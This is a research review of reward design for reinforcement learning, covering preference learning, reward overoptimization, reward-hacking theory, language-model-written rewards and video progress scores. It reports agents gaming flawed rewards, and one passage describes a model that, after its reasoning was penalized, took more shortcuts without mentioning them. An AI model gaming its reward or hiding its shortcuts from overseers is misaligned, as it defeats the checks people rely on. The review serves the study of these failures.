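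Some designs limit what a step reward can influence. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) scores partial completion but uses the score only to compare failed attempts with one another. The agent can then learn which failure came closest, and the score does not distort comparisons among successes.

Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, argue that software can detect a bad action more reliably than it can recognise progress. A program can easily tell that an agent has phoned someone outside business hours or deleted files, but not whether a conversation is going well. Their method keeps the outcome reward and adds a penalty to each forbidden action. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on command-line tasks with five random seeds:

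| | Outcome reward only | With penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 12.2% | 9.7% |
| Harmful actions per attempt | 3.71 | 0.66 |
| Productive actions per attempt | about 4 | about 13 |

The difference in completed tasks is well within the variation between seeds, though the agent completed so few that the test could easily have missed a real drop. The agent did not avoid harm by doing less. In a separate test without the outcome reward, penalties alone reduced success to zero on every seed, because the agent could avoid them by doing nothing. Li and Shi also found that rewards for progress helped only when the agent sometimes got partway through a task.

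Their penalties express real requirements, and a program can check each one against what the agent did. A penalty on what a model writes about its actions is riskier. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Google reported that openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

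## Can a reward learned from human preferences do better?

Most people can recognise a good backflip, but few could write a reward function for one. Preference learning therefore learns the reward from people's judgements. Kaufmann and colleagues recommend it over hand-shaped rewards, so it should have to pass the same tests of efficiency and robustness.

### From choices to a reward

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, developed the version on which much later work builds. It has four steps:

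1. The agent acts under its current policy, and the software cuts short clips from the recording.
2. A person watches two clips and picks the better one, calls them equal, or says that they can't be compared.
3. The software adjusts the reward model to predict these choices.
4. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the agent on the reward model's output.

The steps then repeat, so people see new behaviour as the agent improves.

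The third step relies on the Bradley-Terry formula, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. The reward model gives a number to every step in a clip, and these add up to a predicted return, R₁ for the first clip and R₂ for the second. The predicted chance that a person prefers the first clip is

P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

With predicted returns of 3 and 2, the predicted probability that the person chooses the first clip is 20.1 / (20.1 + 7.4), or about 73%. If the person chooses the first clip, the software raises that clip's rewards a little and lowers the other's. If the person chooses the second, the software makes a larger change in the opposite direction, because that choice had a predicted probability of only 27%.

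Only the difference between the returns matters. Returns of 103 and 102 also give 73%, so comparing clips of equal length can't show whether a typical step should earn a positive or a negative reward.

Christiano and colleagues made some practical changes to this scheme. They assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the 73% to about 71% and caps predictions at 95%. They also trained several reward models, averaged their outputs, and asked people about the pairs on which the models disagreed most. Choosing pairs this way made the results worse on some tasks.

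### The 2017 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on tasks that already had a reward function. They hid this function from the agent and used it to measure the results. They also compared human raters with a simulated rater that always chose the clip with the higher true reward.

On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. For each comparison, a person took three to five seconds to choose between two clips, each one or two seconds long. With 1,400 simulated comparisons, agents did slightly better than with the true reward. The researchers suggest that the learned reward was better shaped, because it gave positive rewards to behaviour that usually came before success.

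On the Ant task, in which a four-legged robot learns to move, feedback from human raters worked much better than feedback from the simulated rater. The humans had instructions to prefer clips in which the robot was "standing upright", so they in effect supplied a shaping reward. The task's own reward function already had a bonus for staying upright, but it didn't help as much. Human raters also in effect shaped the reward in the driving game Enduro, where an agent exploring at random rarely overtakes another car. They favoured any progress toward overtaking, and the agent trained on their choices beat a standard algorithm trained on the true reward.

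Results on the seven Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 human comparisons per game. Training on simulated preferences came close to training on the true reward on Pong and BeamRider but never matched it on Breakout or Space Invaders. With human raters, the agent failed to beat the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Each result with human raters comes from a single training run, so small differences from the results with simulated preferences are weak evidence.

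The method is intended for tasks that have no reward function. One agent learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. Another learned to run on one leg from 800.

### Robots in 2026

Asking raters only which of two recordings is better overall can hide a trade-off. If a robot sets a table quickly in one recording and carefully in the other, two raters may disagree about which is better, and their answers won't show why. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) lets people name the qualities that matter, such as speed or carefulness, and choose the better recording on each. A single reward model learns all of these judgements, with the name of the quality as an input.

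The method was tested on two simulated tasks and four real ones, including folding shorts and putting toast on a plate. It outperformed methods that used a sparse reward for success or a single overall preference by 38 percentage points. This is good evidence that people can teach a real robot through comparisons, and that the question they are asked makes a big difference. It doesn't show an advantage over hand-shaped rewards, because neither alternative used them.

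*MAPL* compares a learned reward with one written by an expert, but its raters are language models rather than people. GPT-5-mini judged a simulated four-legged robot separately on speed, stability and smoothness. Over five training runs on each of four terrains, agents trained on the learned reward followed their commands at least as well as agents trained on the expert's ten-term reward.

*MAPL* exaggerates in describing this as eliminating task-specific reward engineering. The designers gave smoothness a weight of 0.1 on flat and hilly ground and 0.25 on stairs and obstacles. Their instructions to the language model also described good walking in some detail, including a steady body height and few stumbles. They thus moved part of the shaping from equations into a prompt, which is probably easier to write but still carries their ideas about how a robot should walk.

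Many other experiments replace human raters with a formula. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) uses scripted users with different tastes on four simulated walking and running tasks, and changes 16% or 28% of their answers to imitate mistakes. *PAWS* (2026) also tests its method only in simulation, and warns that such methods can inherit the biases of human raters. *OHP-RL* (2026) is one of the exceptions, and treats a person's corrections of a real robot arm as preferences. Scripted raters make experiments cheap and repeatable, but their answers come from a reward function that is already known. Such tests can show that an algorithm recovers that function from choices, but they reveal much less about goals that nobody can write down.

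### If people judge decisions

The formula assumes that people judge a clip by the reward earned within it. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) argue that people instead judge how well the agent acted. Suppose an agent loses one point per step until it reaches a goal. In one clip it takes two steps toward the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. The agent earns −2 in both clips, so the formula predicts that people would choose each equally often, but most people would prefer the first.

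Their alternative uses regret, the amount of return the agent gave up by not acting as well as possible. The first clip has a regret of 0, and the second has a regret of 4 because the agent wasted two steps and needs two more to get back. With the negated regrets, 0 and −4, in place of the returns, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the first clip a 98% chance of being preferred. An earlier study by some of the same researchers found that regret explained real human choices better than reward did.

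If people do judge by regret, software that assumes they judge by reward will learn something else. The numbers that best explain the choices are the optimal advantages,

A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

which are 0 for the best action in each state and negative for any worse one.

Using optimal advantages as the reward is equivalent to shaping with V*, so an agent can choose well by looking only at the next reward. Knox and colleagues tested whether this still holds when the advantages are learned imperfectly. In each of 100 small tasks, they fitted an approximation to 100,000 simulated regret-based preferences, and Q-learning was faster with it than with the true reward. Some of the success of preference learning may therefore come from heavy shaping that nobody designed.

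An error in the constant that comparisons can't determine can change which behavior earns the most reward. In the corridor with γ = 0.9, suppose the reward model has learned the advantages perfectly, except that every score is 0.2 too high. Walking from the far cell to the goal now earns 0.54, while stepping forward and back forever earns 1.19, so the agent never finishes. If every score is 1 too low, walking to the goal earns −2.71 and entering the dead end earns −1.81, so the agent ends the run in the dead end. Both faulty reward models predict people's choices between clips of equal length as well as the correct one does.

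Knox and colleagues found the same pattern in 90 small grid tasks. They predicted that an agent would avoid finishing if some loop had a positive total reward, and would hurry to finish if every loop had a negative one. They compared agents trained on the learned scores with agents that took the highest-scoring action, a choice the constant can't affect. Of 1,080 comparisons, 75 showed a difference, 73 of them in the predicted direction.

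One remedy is to let some clips continue past the end of a run, with zero reward for every step after it. This gives the reward model a fixed reference point, which brought the best score in each state closer to 0, but not to 0. Another common practice is to make every run the same length, so that the constant adds the same amount to each. Neither helps if the effects of the actions later change, a problem Fu, Luo and Levine found with advantages learned from demonstrations.

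### Training a new agent on an old reward

Researchers usually judge a learned reward by the agent that trained alongside it. But the reward model was fitted to clips of that agent's behaviour, and so to the kinds of states that agent visits. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) froze the learned rewards and trained new agents on them from scratch.

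Their first task was HalfCheetah, a simulated runner, with 2,000 simulated comparisons. They varied how long the original agent practised between rounds of comparisons, from one million steps in total to eight million. For each amount, they learned ten rewards and trained five new agents on each. More practice made the original agents run better, but new agents trained on the resulting rewards ran worse.

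This may be because, with eight million steps, most of the clips showed good running. The comparisons therefore contained little information about how to get from bad running to good, which an untrained agent needed but the original agent no longer did.

The second task was a grid with two rooms, where the agent earned reward for staying in one of them. The original agents rarely left that room, so the reward model's scores for the other room were largely accidental, and some were very high. New agents trained on a single reward model did much better than the original in some runs and earned almost no reward in others. When McKinney and colleagues averaged five reward models, the accidental high scores fell, and every new agent did at least as well as the original.

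These tasks are simple, and more practice did no comparable harm in another small grid. Still, the failures resemble the reward overfitting that Booth and colleagues found in hand-written rewards. Engineers should test a learned reward on new agents before reusing it with a better algorithm, but those who need only the original policy can keep it and discard the reward.

### High accuracy and the wrong behaviour

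An agent can also fail when the reward model it was trained on predicts nearly every preference correctly. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* with three simulated tasks: reaching for a target, feeding a patient and scratching an itch. They fitted each reward model to 52,326 simulated preferences, tested it on held-out preferences, and then trained agents on each model three times.

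| Task | Test preferences predicted correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The agents had found behaviour that scored highly under the learned reward, so the training algorithm did not cause their failure. On the reaching task, the learned reward gave the failing agents an average return of 45.0, compared with 3.4 for agents trained on the true reward.

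The reaching arm folded up and spun. Faster movement was weakly correlated with high reward in the recorded examples, and spinning let the agent exploit that correlation at speeds far beyond those in the recordings. In the feeding task, the spoon approached the patient's mouth from the front in nearly every recording. The reward model learned to reward continued movement in that direction instead of a shorter distance to the mouth, so it gave more reward for moving the spoon behind the patient's head.

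Kaufmann and colleagues criticised shaped rewards for rewarding behaviour that merely accompanies success. Tien and colleagues found the same fault in learned rewards, where it was harder to see. On the reaching task, removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds greatly improved the results. Simulated rating errors made the agents much worse, though the reward models' accuracy stayed high. Some reward models with 99.5% accuracy produced worse behaviour than others with 98.5% accuracy that had learned from less data.

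Missing information hurt performance even more. In another feeding experiment, success fell from 97% to 4% when the reward model could no longer observe the food. The robot failed because it spilled the food while bringing the spoon to the mouth. An agent with the same limited view succeeded 99% of the time when it trained on the true reward. On the scratching task, neither more data nor a larger network fixed the problem. Performance improved sharply only when the designers added an input showing whether a scratch had occurred, which is close to writing part of the reward by hand.

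Tien and colleagues collected all the preferences before training the agents, so nobody could mark the spinning arm as a failure. Christiano and colleagues had already seen this problem in Pong, where agents trained on a fixed set of comparisons sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so they rallied almost endlessly. They concluded that people need to keep giving feedback as the agent learns. That isn't always possible, and *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) studies the problem using fixed sets of preferences.

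### Optimizing too far

Even a useful reward model becomes less reliable as an agent pursues higher scores. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because enough human labels would have been too expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of these to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized against the small models and measured the true gain with the large one.

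They used two methods, PPO and best-of-n, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. To measure how far the answers had moved from those of the original model, they used the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If d is its square root, the true gain was close to

- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- PPO: d(α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the reward model. As an illustration, let α be 1 and β be 0.25. Choosing the best of about 150 answers gives d = 2 and a gain of 1, the highest possible. Choosing the best of about 22,000 gives d = 3 and a gain of only 0.75, although the chosen answer has a higher score. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula to results for up to 1,000 answers, then correctly predicted what would happen with up to 60,000.

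Larger reward models and more data increased the gain. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance, so the few hundred comparisons that taught a simulated robot to run would not have been enough here. A common safeguard is to penalise the agent for moving away from its original behaviour. In these experiments, the penalty worked no better than stopping training early, though the researchers caution that this may depend on their settings. Tien and colleagues found that a similar penalty made the agents worse on their tasks.

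Some newer methods train a language model directly on preferences, with no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods have the same overoptimization problem, and that the PPO formula also fits their results.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) worked out how the gain depends on the number of comparisons in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They treat the quality of each answer as a random draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Since M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, the best result that the data can support is the best of 2M draws, which rises very slowly with M. If K is the limit on the KL divergence and p is the share of answers relevant to a given question, the gain can't exceed

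σ√(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

With p = 1 and no limit on K, a 500-fold increase in labelling, from M = 600 to M = 300,000, raises this ceiling by only a little over a third, from about 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations. The formula also gives a guide to how far to optimize, since K should grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction over the same range of M, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the rater and learned reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The peak gain closely followed the square root of log M. For the smallest model, log M fitted about as well, so the exact curve is uncertain, but growth in proportion to M fitted badly. Growth remained slow when random errors changed a third of the labels. They did no reinforcement learning and used no human raters, so it is unknown whether their curve holds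 for either.

### When is a proxy safe to optimize?

These failures raise the question of whether a better reward model could be safe no matter how hard an agent optimized it. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) set out what that would require. They call a proxy reward hackable if one policy can have a higher expected return than another under the proxy but a lower one under the true reward. If the proxy is unhackable, an agent can never raise its expected proxy return while lowering its expected true return.

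They illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. If the robot never chooses at random, a proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because it gives no reward for the kitchen but never reverses one of the owner's preferences.

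That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans just the kitchen, and another tosses a coin and cleans just the attic on heads or nothing on tails. The first is worth 1 to the owner and the second 0.5 on average, but the proxy gives them 0 and 0.5.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this holds in general. If a policy can choose actions with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only when it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or when one of the two rewards makes every policy equally good. Considering only nearly optimal policies doesn't help. For a finite set of policies, other unhackable proxies exist under a mild condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found missing from the original theorem.

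Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable". They recommend using such rewards to train a policy in a safe setting, then checking the policy before release. The theorem applies equally to hand-written proxies, such as the driving rewards that undervalued crashes. Potential-based shaping with a fixed potential avoids this problem, but only when added to a reward that is already correct.

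The definition is also very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A dishwashing robot's reward counts as hackable if it fails to value solving climate change, though the robot is unlikely to find a policy that does so. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), which uses preferences to correct a hand-written reward, discusses a looser definition by Laidlaw and colleagues. Under this definition, the proxy must correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, and hacking occurs only if the proxy's best policy earns less true reward than that reference. A designer has a realistic chance of meeting this standard, since the proxy can be wrong about many policies as long as optimizing it still leads to an improvement.

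### What people gain and pay

Preference learning is most useful when people know what they want but can't express it in terms of states and actions, as with the backflip or a robot that sets a table with care. People can also give hints without doing any arithmetic, as the raters did for the Ant. Christiano and colleagues found that people compare clips much more consistently than they score them, so comparing clips may help people avoid the mistake of Booth and colleagues' participants, who scored states one at a time.

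Labeling can be quick. At three to five seconds each, 700 comparisons take between 35 minutes and an hour, about as long as Booth and colleagues' participants had to design a reward. No one in either experiment tried both methods on the same task, so the results don't show which method makes better use of that time. The number of comparisons is much larger for language models, and the slow growth that Aouad and colleagues found means that more labels soon stop helping much.

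A learned reward is also harder to inspect. Knox, Allievi and colleagues needed only a few additions to find that a published driving reward scored crashing halfway above staying parked, but a neural network has no list of terms to add up. Engineers can check whether it ranks examples as people do, but Tien and colleagues' reward models passed such a test and still trained a robot arm to spin. Finding that fault requires training an agent, watching what it does and collecting more comparisons, so preference learning also involves trial and error. However, a rater only has to pick the better clip, while the designer of a shaped reward has to change a weight after each failure.

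## Can software write or correct the reward function?

Hand-shaped rewards and preference learning both involve trial and error, and software can now do part of that work. Language models can write and revise reward code, and vision models can estimate a robot's progress on its task from video. Other methods keep the human-written reward but correct its mistakes.

### Language models that write reward code

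Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, automated the trial-and-error design that most practitioners do by hand. Their system needs a short description of the task, the simulator's source code without its reward function, and a task metric F that scores a trained policy. The search has five steps:

1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions in Python.
2. The software trains a policy with PPO on each function that runs without errors.
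3. It scores the policies with F and keeps the best reward.
4. It gives GPT-4 the code for that reward, along with the values of F and of each reward term at several points in training.
5. GPT-4 writes 16 new versions, and the cycle repeats.

The values of the separate terms help GPT-4 decide what to change. In one example, a robot hand had to turn an object to a target orientation. GPT-4 made the rotation reward steeper, changed the formula for the distance between fingertips and object, and added a penalty for fast spinning. When the researchers gave GPT-4 only F, without those values, the average score on nine tasks fell by 28.6%.

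Each search lasted five rounds, and the researchers ran five searches per task, so one task could take 400 training runs. They tested 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. Nine were standard tasks such as walking or flying a quadcopter, and 20 required a pair of robot hands. They report that Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of the tasks, with an average improvement of 52%. The 83% seems to include ties, because Eureka did at least as well as the experts on 24 of the 29 tasks, which is also 83%.

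The comparison is biased in both directions. The PPO settings had been tuned for the human rewards, which put Eureka at a disadvantage. But Eureka chose among hundreds of candidates using the same metric as the final comparison, while the human rewards stayed as published. Eureka also kept whichever reward worked best with one version of PPO, which risks the reward overfitting that Booth and colleagues described.

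The search produces an ordinary shaped reward. The one for the robot hand is a sum of three terms with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and −0.2, and no theorem guarantees that it preserves the best policy. Human knowledge still helped on several two-handed tasks, where searches that started from the human reward beat both that reward and Eureka's own. Ma and colleagues suggest that designers know which quantities matter but are less good at combining them, which fits the mistakes that Booth and colleagues' participants made.

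The search also depends on the quality of F. If every candidate scores zero, the software has no basis for choosing among them, and if F omits something, the search does not select for it. In another experiment, a person guided the search with written comments on how a simulated humanoid ran. The resulting robot ran a little slower than the one selected by F but with a steadier gait, and most of the 20 people who compared videos preferred it.

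### When a better metric is hard to write

In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) reran Eureka with GPT-5 and found a clearer case. They wanted a humanoid to stand behind a package, keep contact with it and push it to a target. Eureka's humanoid threw the package, which satisfied a metric that measured only where the package ended up.

Their own system selects rewards with a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input. The model divides the instruction into subtasks, analyzes videos of each trained policy, and scores every subtask from 0 to 1 with an explanation. In one round, it detected that the robot was pushing with its torso. It then rewrote the code to multiply the reward for moving the package by the lower of the two hands' contact scores, so that pushing without both hands earned nothing. The robot delivered the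 package reliably within the first two rounds, but its instruction-following score kept rising, from 0.30 to 0.68.

| Reward | Success, 12 tabletop tasks | Instruction score | Success, 4 humanoid tasks | Instruction score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| Eureka with GPT-5 | 0.87 | 0.87 | slightly above 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Reward Design Agent | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.70 |

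The instruction scores are probably too high for the new system. GPT-4.1 assigned them from videos, and the system had selected its rewards using GPT-5's scores for similar videos. The success rates don't depend on such a judge, and they were higher with both kinds of machine-written reward than with the hand-written ones. Again, though, each search could choose among 20 or 40 candidates, while there was only one version of each human reward.

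An agent can also pursue a machine-written shaping reward at the expense of the task, just as it can with a hand-written one. In a basketball task, the reward for catching the ball consistently discouraged the robot from learning to throw it.

These searches take a lot of computation because each candidate reward needs its own training run. In Lee and colleagues' tests on two tasks, going from one candidate per round to eight raised the success rate from 0.20 to 1.0. The more recent *MLREF* (2026) repeats its whole search three times per task and keeps the best reward. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the amount of searching to treating a complicated task as a single unit, so it has the language model write simpler rewards for short subtasks.

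### Scoring progress from video

Reward code usually reads exact positions and forces from a simulator, but a real robot may have only its cameras. A progress model takes a task description and some images and returns a number for how much of the task is complete.

In *Robo-Dopamine*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained such a model on about 3,400 hours of video of robots and people. Human annotators divided successful demonstrations into stages by marking the key moments. The software took the same number of frames from every stage and gave the i-th of the M sampled frames a progress of i/M. In a task with four stages, each stage therefore counts for a quarter of the progress, even if one takes ten times as long as another.

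The model compares a before image with an after image and predicts a "hop". A forward hop is the share of the remaining task the robot has completed, and a backward hop is the share of its earlier progress it has lost. Going from 0.6 to 0.8 progress is a hop of 0.5, because the robot has covered half of the remaining 0.4. Falling from 0.6 to 0.3 is a hop of −0.5. Applying hops one after another keeps total progress between 0 and 1, whereas adding up predicted changes in progress could push it outside that range.

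Small errors still accumulate over a long run. The software therefore makes three estimates of progress, one from the previous image, one from the starting image and one from an image of the goal, and averages them. It uses the result as a potential:

reward = (1 if the task is complete, otherwise 0) + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

Tan and colleagues warn that a more obvious reward, the plain change in progress Φ(s') − Φ(s), can teach a robot to stop just short of the goal. Suppose a robot is holding a plug against a socket, at a progress of 0.9. One more push completes the task 40% of the time, bringing progress to 1, and otherwise drops the plug, which ends the run at a progress of 0. The expected reward for pushing is 0.4 × 0.1 − 0.6 × 0.9 = −0.5, while the reward for waiting is 0. Even an extra reward of 1 for success raises the expected reward for pushing only to −0.1, so the robot still does better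 by holding the plug in place.

In the potential-based form, with a potential of zero at the end of a run, pushing is also worth −0.5. But waiting now earns a small negative reward at every step, for a total of −0.9 if the robot waits forever. Pushing is better by 0.4, the same margin as without shaping.

On three real tasks, removing the potential-based form cut the success rate from 85.0% to 41.3%, and the robots did stop at states that were nearly good enough. The missing discount factor γ may not explain the whole drop, because the version without the potential-based form in the researchers' analysis also lacks a separate reward for success. Jeon and colleagues left out γ with little apparent harm, but their humanoid had a much larger reward for following commands, while progress supplied most of the feedback in these three tasks.

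The guarantee doesn't ensure that the robot finishes the task, because the same model's progress estimate also determines the completion reward. The software gives the reward of 1 once estimated progress reaches 0.95, so shaping preserves the best policies for reaching that score. The robot can therefore earn the full reward for an unfinished task if the model overestimates its progress. One version of the method partly protects against this by comparing the estimates made from the starting image and the goal image. When these disagree, as they tend to in unfamiliar scenes, the software mostly ignores the new score.

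### How well video rewards work

| Training method | Success, 10 simulated tasks | Attempts needed | Success, 8 real tasks | Attempts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying 50 demonstrations | 31.5% | – | 9.8% | – |
| Reward for success only | 79.9% | 560 | 68.0% | 183 |
| Robo-Dopamine | 81.0% | 395 | 95.2% | 150 |

The attempts are those each method needed to reach 80% of its final success rate. In simulation, the progress reward made learning faster but hardly changed the final result. The real robots improved more, but the two rewards were used with different learning algorithms there, so the reward may not account for all of the improvement. The model also needed one demonstration of each new task. Without it, the average on the three real tasks in the ablation fell from 85.0% to 63.2%.

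Zhang, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *RoboStep*, report a much worse result for five other video rewards. They trained policies from scratch with PPO on 75 simulated tasks:

| Reward | Average success |
|---|---|
| The benchmarks' own rewards | 67.0% |
| RoboStep, with simulator rules checking each step | 58.8% |
| RoboStep, with a vision-language model checking each step | 49.0% |
| Reward for success only | 8.8% |
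| Five video progress rewards | 4.4% to 11.8% |

Four of the five video rewards did worse than a reward for success alone. Robo-Dopamine was not among them, and its policies started with more help, including demonstrations of the tasks. A video reward may therefore be good enough to improve a partly trained robot but too unreliable to train one from scratch.

RoboStep combines reward code with a simpler use of vision. One model divides the task into steps and writes a dense reward for each. During training, a second model uses camera images only to classify the current step as complete or incomplete. When the step is complete, the software adds a one-time bonus and switches to the next step's reward. On tasks with cloth or liquid, this visual check worked better than simulator rules, probably because a finished fold is hard to define by positions.

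Part of RoboStep's advantage comes from telling the policy which step it is on. In a separate test on some of the tasks, average success fell from 67.8% to 46.9% when the policy didn't receive the step number.

Other studies show how video scores go wrong. *RoboReward* (2026) describes a robot that opened a drawer but received only 2 out of 5 from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model designed for robotics. The model also scored failed attempts too high. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), an agent learning to assemble a nut collected more and more reward from a vision-language model without completing the task. *Beyond Pixels* points out that such models' scores fluctuate between consecutive images. If true progress is 0.005 per step and the scores vary by 0.02, most of the change from one step to the next is noise.

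Standard tests can miss these faults. Robo-Dopamine's largest model scored about 0.95 out of 1 for putting shuffled video frames in the right order, but any score that rises with time would pass such a test, as Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) note in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*. They tested 27 models on 1,117 videos of real robots. The best final scores were reliable enough to separate good runs from bad ones. But step-by-step scores tracked the time elapsed in a run more closely than the state of the task, and no model signalled when the camera couldn't see the decisive detail.

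### Treating a written reward as evidence

Instead of replacing a designer's reward, software can try to infer what the designer meant by it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the written reward as evidence about the true one. In the paper's example, a robot has to reach a target, preferably along dirt paths rather than over grass. The designer tests it only on dirt and grass, but the robot later comes across lava. The written reward has no sensible value for lava, so the robot may drive straight through it.

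Their method assumes that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it leads to good behaviour in the conditions the designer had in mind:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true return in the training conditions)

The return is the true reward a robot would receive by following the written reward function. β sets how competent we assume the designer to be. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward function.

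Suppose lava is equally likely to be worth 0 or −10 per cell. No route in the training area crossed lava, so the written reward doesn't change those odds. A shortcut over three lava cells that saves 2 points of travel time has a net gain of 2 if lava is harmless and a net loss of 28 if it isn't, so a cautious robot goes round. The robot can be more confident about grass, because a designer who liked grass would have noticed the robot avoiding it.

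This resembles training against the worst plausible reward, except that the set of plausible rewards comes from what the designer did and didn't test. It can also help when two features always occurred together in training. In one test, one sensor classified a cell as a target and the other classified it as grass. A robot that optimized the reward as written went to that cell, while the cautious robot went to one that both sensors classified as a target.

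This caution may also make a robot avoid harmless places. If it encountered neither paved roads nor lava in training, it has no basis for treating the road as safer. The method also needs a model of the training conditions and a list of features that might matter. An exact calculation would require working out the robot's behaviour under every reward the designer could have written, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use approximations. The central assumption can also fail, because designers can get a reward wrong even for the task they are working on, as many of Booth and colleagues' participants did.

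### Learning how much a hint should count

If the original reward is correct and only the hints are doubtful, software can learn how much weight to give them. Hu and colleagues proposed a method for this in 2020, and Bahrpeyma lists "bi-level" shaping as a separate family. The name refers to two nested problems. The inner problem is to train an agent on the original reward plus the weighted hints, and the outer problem is to choose the weights so that the trained agent earns as much of the original reward as possible.

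In the corridor with γ = 0.9, the bonus of 0.5 per forward step kept the agent from ever finishing. If the software multiplies the bonus by a weight w, walking to the goal is worth 0.81 + 1.36w and stepping back and forth is worth 2.63w. Walking to the goal is better whenever w is below about 0.63, so halving the bonus is enough. An outer loop could find this out by measuring the original reward, which is 0 for an agent trained with w = 1 and 0.81 for one trained with w = 0.5.

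In this example, the original return is zero for a perfectly trained agent at every weight above 0.63, so a small change from w = 1 doesn't show which direction is better. Real agents act partly at random, so their return changes more gradually with the weight, but the method still needs an agent that sometimes earns the original reward. It also can't help if that reward is wrong.

### Repairing a reward with comparisons

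*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, by Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, is about rewards that are wrong. Its method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, keeps the written reward and adds a learned correction g:

repaired reward = written reward + g(s, a, s')

The correction is a neural network that can raise or lower the reward for any step. If the written reward is mostly right, this network has less to learn than a network that produces the whole reward.

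The method also needs a reference policy, which might come from simple rules or a few demonstrations. In each round, the software trains an agent on the repaired reward, records runs by that agent and the reference policy, and collects judgments of which run in each pair is better. It then updates the correction using all the judgments so far.

The reference policy provides runs that the agent wouldn't produce. In the researchers' example, an agent has to water tomatoes on a grid. A sprinkler makes all the tomatoes look watered, and the written reward is based on how they look, so the agent goes to the sprinkler and stays there. A rival method compared only the agent's own runs. In the better ones, the agent passed a few tomatoes on the way to the sprinkler, so the method raised the reward for those tomatoes, and the agent never explored the rest of the grid.

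The software trains the correction by minimising a loss with three parts:

- **Preferences.** The Bradley-Terry formula penalises a repaired reward that fails to predict the answers.
- **Pairs that the written reward ranks correctly.** A penalty on the square of g, added up over each run, keeps the correction small for both runs.
- **Pairs that it ranks wrongly.** The same penalty applies only to the run that the person preferred.

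The third part favors fixing a mistake by lowering the reward for the worse run. Suppose the written reward gives 10 to the run a person likes less and 6 to the one they prefer. Raising the second by 5 or lowering the first by 5 would correct the order equally well, but raising the second adds 25 to the penalty, while lowering the first adds nothing. Without this rule, the correction would increase the reward for whatever the reference policy did, including its mistakes. That happened in the tomato grid when the researchers used the first part alone, and the agent learned to copy the reference policy, which watered only a few tomatoes.

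This design suits written rewards that score bad behaviour too highly. Some rewards have the opposite fault, so the two penalties weaken as the software collects more pairs that the written reward ranks correctly. With a tomato reward that wrongly penalised three of the nine tomato cells, the method needed more comparisons but still came close to the best possible result.

They tested it on four tasks in which the written reward was known to cause reward hacking:

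| Task | What an agent does under the written reward | Reference policy | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic policy | Keeps strict lockdowns when infections are low | Imitates past government policies | 6,241 |
| Insulin dosing | Saves money at the expense of the patient's health | Imitates a few runs of a standard controller | 1,521 |
| Motorway traffic | Blocks the slip road so that other cars go faster | Imitates a few runs of a driver model | 361 |
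| Watering tomatoes | Stays at the sprinkler | Waters only some of the tomatoes | 361 |

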